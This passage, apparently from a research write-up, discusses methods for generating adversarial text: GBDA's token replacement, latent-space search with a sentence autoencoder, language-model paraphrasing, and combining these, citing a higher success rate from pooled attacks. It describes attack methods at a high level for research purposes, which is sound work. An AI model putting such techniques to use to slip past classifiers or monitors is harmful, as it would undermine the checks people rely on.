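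An optimisable objective isn't enough by itself, since GBDA has one but can only replace tokens. With a sentence autoencoder, one small step in latent space can change the whole sentence while a trained decoder produces the wording, though how much this helps depends on the quality of the decoder.

The methods could also be combined. A language model can write a paraphrase that shares few words with the original, which a search that stays close to the original's code might never reach. A latent search could then start from that paraphrase and make small adjustments, scoring each one. Zinkovich and colleagues got a higher success rate by pooling all their attacks, which suggests that such combinations are worth trying.
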